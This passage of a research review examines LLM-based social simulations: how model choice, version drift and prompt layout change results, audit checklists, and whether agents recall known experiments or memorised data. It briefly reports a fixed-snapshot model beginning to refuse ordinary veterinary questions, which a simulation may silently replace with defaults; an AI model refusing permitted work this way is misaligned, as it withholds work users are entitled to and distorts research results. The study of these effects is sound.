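Kuroki and colleagues' framework, Shachi, keeps an agent's parts separate, so they could replace the language model without changing anything else. They reran EconAgent's economy with a range of widely used models, each making the decisions of 100 agents over 240 months.

Every model produced both the Phillips curve and Okun's law. This is weak evidence that the models behave alike, because the surrounding code accounts for much of the pattern. Unemployment was consistently higher with GPT-4.1 Nano than with the other models, and growth was markedly stronger with GPT-4.1. The slope of Okun's law also varied, so the same fall in unemployment went with different amounts of extra output depending on the model.

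Any of these models would do for studying whether such regularities can arise at all. But an estimate of how many jobs a tax change eliminates would depend on the model chosen, and the experiment doesn't compare the models with a real economy, so it can't show which is closest.

Kuroki and colleagues also swapped models in a role-playing test where pairs of agents hold conversations. The score for how well the agents' relationship fared dropped from 3.36 with GPT-4o-mini to 2.88 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute the drop to the model, but the evidence is weak because each score is an average of three runs, the standard deviation across the GPT-4o-mini runs was 0.62, and the temperature also changed, from 0.5 to 0.

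### Newer versions are not reliably better

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tests whether each new model release simulates people better than the last, as the work on scale might suggest. It uses the Lithuanian workplace survey from the same researchers' earlier audit, with the same 100 personas throughout. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and combines five comparisons with the real survey: the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions, the consistency of one scale, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and the differences between groups. The real answers of the same 100 people score 0.89.

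In five of the ten product lines compared, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain. No newest release scored higher than an earlier one by that much. Among all 47 models that write out their answers, MiniMax M3 scored highest at 0.81, and the recent GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest at 0.51.

The size of some of these differences is uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.23 below the older gpt-5.4-mini, and about 70% of that gap comes from the indirect effect, which the researchers call the least stable part of the score. The indirect effect also differs a lot between two random samples of 100 real people. The models ran with little or no reasoning before answering, which may hold back newer releases more than older ones. Still, the study provides no evidence that a newer model is a safer choice.

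This is consistent with the findings of Ziems and colleagues, who compared base models of different scales and measured how much probability each assigned to human answers. A new commercial release may also differ in its post-training, which is meant to make it a better assistant but can make it worse at imitating people, such as a tired employee filling in a form.

How a researcher asks for answers can matter more than the model's version. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compared gpt-4o-mini with the newer gpt-5.6-terra on 500 simulated Americans. When each simulated person answered directly, the average error was 11.2 for the older model and 9.5 for the newer one. When the models gave probabilities instead, the errors were 5.3 and 2.1. The newer model was more accurate with both methods, but the older one had a smaller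 error with probabilities than the newer one had with direct answers.

Results can differ even between two versions of a model with the same name. GPT-6 Luna is available both as a model that writes its answers and as a decision model. On the Lithuanian survey, the writing version scored 0.62 and the decision version 0.55. The writing version also reproduced the correlations between questions much better, at 0.57 against 0.34. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could not verify that both versions run the same weights.

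### Models that change or disappear

Bisbee and colleagues provided an early warning that results can depend on the model's version. They gave ChatGPT the same prompt in April and July 2023 and got a different distribution of answers. OpenAI had updated the model in late June. A researcher who correctly repeated the April procedure in July would have failed to reproduce the results.

Researchers usually guard against changes in a model by using a dated version, which the developer promises not to change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) suggests that this is not always enough. It tested a model from the Claude 4.6 generation, which Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot, in June and August. With a low level of reasoning requested, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. By August it had also begun to refuse two questions about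 veterinary cases. In a simulation, a refusal may go unnoticed if the program replaces the missing action with a default.

A second, less certain case comes from *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), which measured how strongly a model that judges AI agents changes those agents' preferences. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were identical and concluded that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. The zeros could also come from a measurement fault, and the experiment did not simulate people.

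It is hard to prove that a model's version caused a difference in results. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reran a published finding about what models believe at the moment they act. The models it compared differed in both release date and product tier, so it does not attribute the difference to version. It also found, using one model on a single day, that changing six settings together was associated with a shift in the results. A paper that reports the model's name but not its settings may therefore omit something just as important.

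The withdrawal of models is the harder problem. Williams and colleagues ran their Dewberry Hollow epidemic on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and Mou and colleagues simulated Twitter movements on the June 2023 version. OpenAI has since withdrawn both, so other researchers can only run the code with a different model, as *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* in effect did for the epidemic with DeepSeek. If the result holds, it is more robust than previously known. If it doesn't, researchers can't tell whether the original was a fluke or the models differ.

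Storing every answer helps a little, because others can then correct the analysis, but they cannot use the stored answers to find out what the agents would have done under a different policy. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed the scoring of their first audit because it had not reversed the models' answers to 13 reverse-worded questions. They rescored the old answers without calling any model. The ranking of the models changed, although the main conclusion held.

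A researcher who saves the parameters of an open-weight model can still run the same model in ten years, even if its developer withdraws or updates it. Ziems and colleagues released the models they had trained, along with their data and code. This benefit is smaller if the researcher rents the model from a hosting service, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did for the open models in their study, because the service controls the software and settings. Saving a model also doesn't make it more accurate, and its information about the public ends at its knowledge cutoff.

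Researchers need not give up fidelity to get this stability. GLM-5.3, the best model in Zheng and colleagues' group simulations, has open weights.

### Where the choice of model matters

Model choice matters least when the agent picks from a short list of actions and the prompt contains nearly all the information the decision depends on. Zhang and colleagues re-ran ten classic agent-based models, where agents chose whether to move or stay, or whether to spread a rumour or ignore it, and the average scores of three language models were within 0.015 of each other. A model can still be too small, as the smallest ones that Blando and colleagues tried could not reliably tell a similar neighbour from a different one. Above that limit, the written rules for movement, infection or prices determine much of the outcome, and a cheap model may do as well as an expensive one.

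The choice of model matters more in social dilemmas, where people choose between their own gain and the group's and each round depends on the last. If a group of agents using one model contributes 95% of what the group gave in the previous round, and a group using another model contributes 100%, the difference compounds. After ten rounds, the first group gives about 60% of its original contribution, while the second still gives all of it.

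Post-training can also make a simulation miss an effect entirely. In an example by Zheng and colleagues, people cooperate only if they think they will benefit, and a new rule raises the share who think so from 25% to 75%. A model that always cooperates, because its training favoured agreeable behaviour, produces 100% cooperation before and after the rule. The simulation therefore shows no effect from a rule that would triple cooperation among people.

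Results may also depend on the model when a simulation covers sensitive behaviour such as drug use, crime or prejudice. Developers train models to be careful on these subjects, and each developer sets different limits. That may be why two of the three models in the drug study put nobody in treatment, though the study did not test for the cause. Results on persuasion may vary by model too. People tend to believe a claim more after hearing it several times, and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the effects of repetition in simulated social media depend on the model.

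Few of these simulations use the most capable models. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 in their group simulations, and Lin and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna for their households. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 have been tested on the Lithuanian survey, but a survey involves no interaction. None of these studies used Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Cost is probably one reason, as a single run of the Chicago simulation takes about 275,000 calls. These three models might do better than those tested so far, but the results of recent releases on the Lithuanian survey are a reason not to assume so without testing.

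## How much do prompt wording and other design choices change the outcome?

After choosing a model, a researcher has to write the prompts, decide how to show each agent its past, and set how many agents act at each step. Papers often mention these choices only in passing. Other sensible choices would sometimes lead to much the same result, but they can also change it a lot. In one simple game, a persona written in prose produced almost complete cooperation, while the same persona written as a bullet list produced mostly conflict.

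### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues had two agents play 10 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents chose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice for that round. Each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player trying to maximize its long-term payoff, and the researchers ran each version 30 times.

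The prose version has two sentences instructing the agent to maximize its payoff, look for patterns to exploit in the opponent's play, and adapt to gain an advantage while staying competitive. The bullet version puts these instructions on four short lines under a heading, and a third version puts them in a table with labels such as "Goal" and "Style".

GPT-5.2 agents with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the prose. The gap was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, a follow-up from October, report nearly the same gaps and add the effects of other changes, in percentage points of cooperation:

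| Model | Persona from prose to bullet list | Persona from prose to table | Largest gap between three descriptions of the game | Largest gap between four layouts of the agent's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 | 9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1 | −8 | 9 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 23% of the time with the bullet list and 97% with the table. The two layouts use almost the same words, so wording can't explain the difference. The effect also depends on the model, since Gemini agents cooperated equally rarely with both layouts. Gemini's figures in the last two columns could be due to chance.

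The three descriptions of the game keep the same payoffs but use standard terms, moral terms (cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person) or the language of risk. With GPT-5.2, the moral version raised cooperation by 19 points over the standard one, so cooperation under the standard version was at most 81%. In the layout experiment, GPT-5.2 agents with the same prose persona cooperated 98% of the time. That experiment also describes the game neutrally, but the standard version adds a line telling the agent to maximize its total points. If that line explains the difference, it lowered cooperation by at least 17 points, even though most readers would take the two descriptions for the same text.

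### How one defection spreads

A small change in one decision can grow because the other agent reacts to it. Suppose two agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every round after that. If neither defects, each finishes with 30 points. Now suppose agent A makes an unprovoked defection in round 1. A gets 5 points and B gets none. In round 2, B retaliates while A, who has seen only cooperation, cooperates, so B gets 5 and A gets none. From round 3 on, both defect and get 1 point a round. Each finishes with 13 points, and that one defection has cut cooperation from 100% to 10%. Against a program that always cooperates, it would have cut A's cooperation only to 90%.

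The same reasoning works with probabilities. If such agents defect unprovoked in 0.2% of rounds, two of them will cooperate about 98% of the time over ten rounds. If they defect unprovoked in 20% of rounds, that falls to about 25%. A prompt that shifts a single decision by about 20 percentage points can shift the outcome by about 73. These rates are hypothetical, but the gap is close to the one in GPT-5.2.

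To measure this growth, Ye and colleagues also had each model play four simple programs, which always cooperate, always defect, choose at random or copy the opponent's last move. In GPT-5.2, the gap between prose and bullet list averaged 27 points against these programs and 75 when the model played a copy of itself. Between the same two conditions, the gap grew from 32 to 78 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 7 to 36 in Gemini, but shrank from 10 to 1 in DeepSeek.

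Interaction between agents can also hide a difference between prompt layouts. Against the simple programs, GPT-5.2 agents given the table cooperated 59 percentage points less on average than those given the prose. When the opponent always cooperated, the table agents earned 2 points more per round, the full gap between the payoffs for defecting (5) and cooperating (3), so they must have defected in practically every round while the prose agents never did. When paired with a copy of themselves, the two kinds of agent cooperated almost equally often. A researcher who tested agents one at a time would have judged the table dangerous and the bullet list much safer.

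The comparison is imperfect because the prompt also changed. An agent playing a program reads that its opponent follows a fixed policy, while an agent playing a copy reads that the other player is a model with the same prompt. Knowing this is itself a reason to cooperate, and two people in a laboratory would not have it. The study has no human players to compare with, so DeepSeek's insensitivity to the bullet list is not evidence that it models people better.

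### Where wording matters less

Other simulations have been less sensitive to such changes. In the simulated Dewberry Hollow epidemic, Williams and Hosseinichimeh changed one phrase at a time and compared how many agents went out at a given level of new infections. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" made no significant difference, and neither did giving the agents different names. Replacing "knows" with "learns" raised the share of agents staying home by about 10 percentage points, perhaps because it makes the threat sound new. Telling agents that they had enough savings raised the share going out by about 9 points, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

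In every version, agents still went out less as cases rose. The test covers one pair of synonyms, one old ChatGPT model and five runs per version. It also treats each simulated day as an independent observation, although the days of one epidemic depend on each other, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a similar result. It measures how likely an AI agent is to choose an opinion, given the share of other agents who hold it. Across five prompt introductions and three models, agents always tended to follow the majority, and the curve relating the two stayed S-shaped, but its steepness and tilt varied. For some pairs of opinions, a group could get stuck on either one under one wording but not under another. A simulation may therefore reliably predict whether people follow a crowd, but not the point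 at which the crowd tips. Rewording can even change the direction of an effect. When Mao and colleagues paraphrased their prompts about drug use, most personas responded differently to losing their homes on some outcomes.

### The echo chamber

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent has a stance on a five-point scale. Agents have about eight neighbours on average, though a few have many more. In each of 15 rounds, about 30% of the agents become active. An active agent sees up to five recent posts from its neighbours, then writes a post, shares one, replies to one or stays silent. The prompt forbids agents to change their stance, so the simulation can show who interacts with whom but not whether echo chambers change opinions.

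One measure is the share of replies and reposts that stay within a stance group. The other, stance assortativity, compares this share with chance:

r = (w − c) / (1 − c)

Here w is the actual share of interactions that stay within groups, and c is the share expected if agents ignored stance. If w is 54% and c is 39%, r is 0.25. An r of 0 means stance makes no difference, and 1 means agents interact only with their own side.

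The researchers tested five design changes with GPT-5.2. Starting with a network in which more neighbours agreed raised r from 0.14 to 0.25 and then to 0.29. Giving the best-connected positions to supporters or opponents of regulation didn't significantly change r, but the share of interactions within groups ranged from 69% with opponents in those positions to 76% with supporters. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised r by 0.03. Raising agents' chance of being active from 30% to 50% made no significant difference, and neither did extending their memory from two rounds to four.

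In the October follow-up, two of these results changed places:

| Change in r, GPT-5.2 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being active, 30% to 50% | Not significant | +0.068 |
| Memory, two rounds to four | Not significant | Not significant |
| Feed, five posts to ten | +0.030 | Not significant (+0.001) |
| Persona, bullet list to prose | Not tested | −0.194 |

The two papers use different statistical tests, but that can't explain why the estimated effect of the feed almost vanished. The other three models' results match the October result for activity, and in all three a longer memory also raised r. Effects of a few hundredths may not replicate even when the same team repeats the experiment with nominally the same settings, but the starting network mattered both times.

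The largest effect in the table again comes from layout. Changing the persona from a list to prose moved r more than going from the least to the most like-minded network did in May. This effect would be easy to miss, because the agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched pairs of decisions. But whose posts they answered changed, and the share of their interactions that crossed to another group rose by about 5 percentage points.

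### Which changes ought to matter?

Ye and colleagues divide all these choices into two classes. A representation change alters only how the prompt presents the simulated world, for example through layout, synonyms, the order of instructions or the form in which an agent sees its history. A design change alters the world itself, for example the network, the size of the feed, the length of memory or the model used to generate decisions. Their checklist, TRAILS, has five kinds of representation change and eight kinds of design change.

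This division doesn't settle which changes should affect the result. Describing the game in moral terms is a representation change, since the payoffs stay the same, but real people react to whether a choice sounds fair or exploitative, so simulated people should too. The network is a design choice, but it is also part of the social question, so if echo chambers form only where neighbours already agree, that is a finding about echo chambers. But a bullet list in the prompt doesn't correspond to anything in people's lives, so a result that depends on it is a fault in the simulation.

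Ye and colleagues therefore also label each change as relevant or irrelevant to the claim being tested. Some labels are debatable. For example, the researchers treat feed size and the chance of being active as irrelevant to the claim that echo chambers form, but real users differ in how often they log on, and a study of platform design might focus entirely on the feed.

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that the simulation model also includes such things as the order in which agents act and what they know at the start. Many simulations introduce a new policy by describing it in every agent's prompt. This assumes that everyone has heard of it, but news takes time to spread and some people never see it. Such a simulation may overstate how quickly a policy takes effect, however the prompt is worded.

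### An audit with four verdicts

Ye and colleagues propose that researchers publish an audit with each claim. The researcher states the claim, lists the changes to test and labels each one as relevant or not. Before seeing any results, the researcher also decides how large a change would overturn the claim. The runs then lead to one of four verdicts:

- **Robust**: the claim survives every change tested, with enough runs and enough kinds of change to judge.
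- **Scope-limited**: it holds only under some of the relevant social conditions, such as a like-minded network.
- **Implementation-sensitive**: a choice that should not matter, such as layout, substantially changes the conclusion.
- **Inconclusive**: the tests are too few or too imprecise to tell.

Whether GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably depends on how the simulation is implemented. The researchers reached two verdicts on the claim that echo chambers form. In May they judged that it held only in some networks, because the share of interactions within groups was 46% in the least like-minded network and 54% in the other two, and they used a 50% cutoff. In October they judged the claim inconclusive because they had set no criterion for what counts as an echo chamber. The later verdict is better because a 50% cutoff suits two equal camps, but these agents fall into three groups. Even in the network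 below the cutoff, they interacted with their own side more than chance would predict.

Setting the criterion first also guards against choosing the version that gives the best result. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, built 252 versions of a simulated survey from nine models at several settings, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions, and compared them with the answers of 85 real people. Versions that did well on one measure, such as ranking the respondents, often did badly on another, such as matching the spread of answers. Cummins then reran a published study in 66 versions. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher could have reported a close match or a poor one without doing anything unusual. The simulated people in this work answered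 alone, and simulations in which agents interact require further design choices.

### Is a full audit worth the cost?

All methods are sensitive to the researcher's choices, including surveys and rule-based simulations. Ye and colleagues accept this but point out that other fields have developed ways of handling the problem, such as running an analysis under every defensible set of choices, while language-model simulations have no standard one. The problem is also harder for language-model simulations. In Schelling's model, a researcher can vary the threshold from 0 to 1 and plot how segregation responds. Prompts have no such scale, so a researcher could not have told from the formats alone that a bullet list would give results further from those of prose than a table would.

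The objection about cost is stronger. The prisoner's dilemma takes 20 calls per run, so an audit of ten versions with 30 runs each needs 6,000 calls per model. The Chicago simulation takes about 275,000 calls per run, so the same audit would need 82.5 million. At hypothetical prices that put one run at $430, it would cost about $129,000 per model. Ye and colleagues reply that an exploratory study needs only a light audit, while a policy recommendation needs a heavy one. They also advise researchers to test the choices most closely tied to the claim and to report which ones they left out.

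Reporting which design choices were not tested is easy and would improve most papers. Deciding which choices to test first is harder, because it requires knowing beforehand which ones matter, and the team's own two echo-chamber studies reached different conclusions about that. Matching the thoroughness of the audit to the stakes also means the most work for large simulations of real places, which are the ones likely to inform policy.

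Researchers might need fewer model calls if they measured how agents respond under each wording and calculated the collective outcome from those responses. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a response measured once can be used to predict the collective outcome on other networks without further calls to the model. The method also identifies the agents whose responses matter most, usually the best-connected ones, so a researcher could audit their prompts first. Personas complicate the calculation because each one needs its own measured response. Memory complicates it more because an agent's decisions then depend on its history, which in the prisoner's dilemma turns a single defection into repeated retaliation.

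## Are the agents behaving like people or recalling known results?

A simulation can match real data even if its agents don't behave like people. Researchers may have written the result into the prompt, for example by telling agents to distrust opposing views and then reporting that opinions polarise. The language model may recognise the experiment and give the outcome reported in its training data. Or it may have memorised the real figures, such as the unemployment rate for each month of 2019. In all these cases the simulation can reproduce a known result and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy, where there is no known result to copy.

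### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles*, the audit of 576 studies in 350 papers, is named after six requirements. The percentages below leave out studies that reported too little to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures the researcher supplies | 93% |
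| Memory | Agents carry something over from one round to the next | 84% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the result | 47% |
| Unawareness | Language models can't tell what the experiment is about | 38% |
| Realism | The study compares its results with real human data | 36% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one requirement and only 14 met all six. The other 37 or so had no identified failures but didn't report enough detail to check every requirement. Not every failure is serious. For instance, a test of whether identical agents can reach an agreement doesn't need varied profiles. The failure rates for minimal control and unawareness are more worrying, because a study that fails either one may only reproduce what its researchers already knew or the model had already learned.

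### Prompts that contain the answer

The researchers looked for steering by giving six recent language models each study's prompt and stated goal, and asking whether the prompt pushed agents towards that goal. On average, the models judged that 50.6% of the prompts did.

This figure is rough because the judges disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The researchers also compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations. The average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49. If two judges each flag half the prompts, a kappa of 0.49 means they agree on about three prompts in four. The models were also more likely than people to treat a personality trait in a persona as steering.

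Even people find it hard to tell a legitimate assumption from one that steers the result. Making most agents selfish would steer a general study of how groups share costs, but it would be a fair starting point for a study of how selfish people share them. The preference figures in the Chicago simulation's prompt are also a legitimate assumption, as long as nobody presents them as a finding from the language model.

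### Recognising the experiment

In the recognition test, the same six models received each study's instructions, along with a prompt to disregard them and work out what the researcher was studying. Other language models judged the answers. The six models identified the purpose in 65.2% of cases overall. The rate was 95% for games about dividing money, 84% for studies of conformity, 62% for markets and 25% for open-ended societies in the style of Smallville.

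An earlier pilot by the same team found a rate of 50.8% with older models such as GPT-4o, and the researchers conclude that the problem gets worse as models improve. They may be right, but the pilot used a different sample of 39 papers, so the difference could come from more recognisable experiments rather than better models. Running old and new models on the same prompts would settle the question.

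The test also probably overstates how often models recognize an experiment during a simulation. Its question mentions replications of social experiments and asks for the name of the phenomenon, while an agent choosing how much to put into a common pot gets no such hint. So the 65.2% measures how often a model can name the experiment, which is an upper limit on how often that knowledge shapes an agent's choices.

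### Five simulations run again

The researchers then re-ran five published simulations with the suspected faults removed. They chose papers that had released complete code, broke at least one of these two principles, and claimed a resemblance to people.

| Simulation | What the re-run changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of agents who believed the news at the end fell from 56% to 33% |
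| Friends and enemies among three agents | Agents had to infer the others' relationships from conversation | Share of balanced triads fell from 61% to 34% |
| Passing on a message | Removed the words "as accurately as possible" | The message drifted from the original faster, by an extra 0.011 per step on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1 |
| Following the crowd | Agents talked with their peers instead of reading a list of their answers | The odds of giving up one's own answer had been 1.5 times as high in the original |
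| Growth of a friendship network | Agents chatted before choosing friends instead of seeing friend counts | A few agents still had very many friends |

Four of the five results weakened in the re-runs. The friendship network kept its broad distribution, so breaking the principles does not by itself make a finding false. The re-runs used older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini), and five papers chosen this way aren't enough to estimate how many of the 576 studies would change.

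The re-runs also contain no new data on people, so a weaker effect is not necessarily less realistic. In the fake-news simulation, agents without the instruction called for independent verification and drew on what the model had learned in training. They used basic geography to reject a story about hurricanes at the equator. In nearly all runs with scientific stories like this one, every agent disbelieved the news within five rounds, although real crowds seldom agree so quickly. The original simulation assumed its confirmation bias, but the re-run without the instruction may be further from human behavior because its agents draw on too much knowledge.

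### Does recognition change what agents do?

The friends-and-enemies simulation gives the most direct evidence. According to the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory and a later extension, relationships among three people are balanced if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. In the original simulation, the prompt told each agent how it felt about the other two and how one of those two felt about the other, then asked whether its opinion would become positive or negative. Some agents named Heider's theory in their reasoning before they answered.

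The researchers changed one feature at a time. Having the agents talk to each other made almost no difference to the share of balanced triads. Giving them varied personalities lowered it by 14 percentage points. The change meant to keep the agents unaware of the theory lowered it by 26 points, as much as all the changes together.

Those 26 points may not all be due to recognition, because hiding the theory also took information away from the agents. The researchers stopped telling agents how the others felt about each other, so the agents had to guess this from a group conversation. An agent that doesn't know that two others are enemies can't take sides between them, whether or not it recognizes Heider's theory. A cleaner test would keep the information the same and compare runs in which agents mention the theory with runs in which they don't.

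The triads also moved clearly towards balance, although the audit suggests that balance disappeared. Each of three agents can like or dislike each of the other two, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. If feelings have to be mutual, as the definition implies, only five of these are balanced. The simulation started from each combination equally often, so about 8% of triads were balanced at the start, compared with 34% at the end.

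Human participants also guess what a study is about. The audit cites a 1959 report by the psychologist Martin Orne in which an effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Researchers can ask people afterwards whether they guessed, and analyse those who didn't separately. This is harder when one language model plays every agent, because all the agents were trained on the same textbooks.

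The same question has caused a dispute over a simulation of how social conventions form. In each round, randomly paired agents each pick one of several arbitrary symbols. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. After enough rounds, the whole population uses the same symbol. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed the game's rules to 14 language models. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating the symbol as the best move after a match, and many also predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that nobody can tell from the outcome whether the agents formed a convention or acted out what they had read about conventions. They also point out that the program itself cuts an agent's list of symbols down to the last one that matched, which makes convergence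 more likely.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended their own simulation in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they asked models how many opponents they faced, the answer was always one. A model that followed the textbook advice for two players would stick to its first successful symbol. Different pairs would then settle on different symbols, and the population would never agree. A small group of agents committed to a new symbol could also overturn an established convention, which shouldn't happen if the other agents were following advice to keep a successful symbol.

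These are good reasons to think the agents respond to what happens in the game, but the evidence is mixed on whether they respond as people do. Small minorities can overturn conventions among the agents, as they can in human groups. However, populations of agents also developed shared preferences for certain symbols, which differed between models, and Flint Ashery and colleagues think this may be peculiar to language models. They also concede that recall is a concern in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In informal tests in early 2024, most models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

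However, recognising an experiment isn't enough for a model to reproduce its result. In the group simulations by Zheng and colleagues, models often predicted an effect correctly but then failed to act it out. So how well a simulation matches human results doesn't show whether the model recognised the experiment.

### Remembering the data

Memorised figures are easier to detect because a researcher can ask the model for them. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that GPT-4o could recall past unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point and, for some dates, the exact level of the S&P 500 share index. They then told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked it to forecast whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, which happens in about half of quarters.

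| Quarters | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 97.6% |
| After 2010, which the model was told to ignore | 98.0% |
| After the model's real knowledge cutoff in October 2023 | 40% |

The instruction made no difference. When the model couldn't have seen the answer, it did no better than chance. Its 40% accuracy is imprecise because only a few quarters had passed since the cutoff, but no plausible margin of error would bring it near 98%.

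Hiding names and dates didn't reliably prevent recognition either. From an earnings call with the names, places, numbers and dates removed, GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture company, and the quarter as the first of 2018. It also identified the company in every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the problem is logical and that better prompts can't solve it. If the outcome was in the model's training data, a correct forecast could come from skill or memory. A wrong forecast doesn't rule out memory, because the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome. The researchers suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Finding a company's name in a document passes this test, but judging how worried a household was in January 2020 fails it, because a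 model trained on text about the pandemic may give a gloomier answer than anyone gave then.

Many economic simulations rely on giving agents only the data that had been published by the simulated date. In SocioVerse2, a service does this for each simulated month. Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a later version would give the agents information nobody had at the time. Zhang and colleagues write that the service prevents look-ahead bias, the use of information from the future. It keeps later data out of the prompt, but for months before the language model's training cutoff, the model can still draw on later information it learned in training.

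*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a check for those months. The researcher first estimates how likely the model is to remember each figure by asking it whether the figure rose or fell. A regression then tests whether the forecasts are better for figures the model is more likely to remember. If they are, some of the apparent skill comes from memory. The same check would work month by month on a simulated index.

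### Tests that memory can't help with

The simplest solution is to test models on events after their knowledge cutoff, which often lowers their scores. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), every model with enough forecasting questions to compare was more accurate on those resolved before its cutoff than on those resolved after. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini to 26 for a Claude Sonnet model.

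Both of these drops come from models that answered directly, without simulated people. In the purchasing managers' simulation, the simulated firms got the direction of change right in 65% of months before the cutoff and 59% after it. The market consensus fell further, from 75% to 52%, although human forecasters could not have been recalling the results in either period. The later months were apparently harder to predict, so the simulation's small drop is no evidence that memory had been helping. Memory may not have helped because each simulated manager reported on a single firm's orders and stocks, which no training text contains.

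Distinguishing a method that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss takes about 150 forecasts (at 80% power and the 5% significance level), or more than 12 years of one monthly index. Developers withdraw their models long before that. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore warn against treating a few months of data after the training cutoff as proof that an earlier result was free of recall. The first version of the consumer-confidence study had only a few such months. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects forecasts before the official figures come out, so its test does not depend on the stated cutoff being accurate.

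A survey gives more data per month because it has many respondents. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data end in September 2021, before the surge in British prices. They gave it the characteristics of real respondents to a Bank of England survey, along with recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else, and asked what each person thought inflation was and would be. They tuned the model's temperature setting on the November 2022 survey and tested the model on the February 2023 survey. They also asked it about later events to confirm that it didn't know about them.

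The simulated answers tracked the survey and the official statistics over short horizons and reproduced some differences by income, housing and social class, but they matched individual respondents only weakly. This is one of the cleanest tests of a simulated population because the price surge was not in the training data, so the model could not have recalled it. However, the prompt contained much of the answer. It gave February figures for food (17%), restaurants (9.8%), energy (88%) and the rest (5%). Weighting these by their shares in the price index gives about 9.9%, close to the official 9.2%, so a model could come close to the average by combining the four numbers.

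Another way to rule out memory is to test models on unpublished results. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Hewitt and others in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of a main set of survey experiments, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. It did about as well on unpublished experiments, which could not have been in its training data. This is the best evidence that a language model can predict people's responses without recalling them. However, the study covers only people answering alone, and the correlations were low for field experiments and for differences between groups such as men and women. Tests of this kind are also rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only this one compared models with people at predicting new scenarios.

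*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) also found no sign that the model was recalling published results. A version of GPT-4o with a training cutoff of October 2023 predicted the findings of papers from 2024 more accurately than those of any earlier year. However, a 2024 publication date is only weak evidence that the model had not seen the findings, because economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal accepts them.

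Researchers can instead alter the setting, as Williams and colleagues did when they invented a town and a virus for their epidemic. But new names don't change the structure of the situation, and Barrie and Törnberg doubt that any renaming would hide a coordination game. They would prefer a game that isn't in any model's training data. However, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models can't stand in for people in scenarios far from their training data. If so, an unfamiliar experiment avoids recall but takes the model beyond what it can do, and researchers need human data on the same experiment to measure how far the model's behavior differs from people's.

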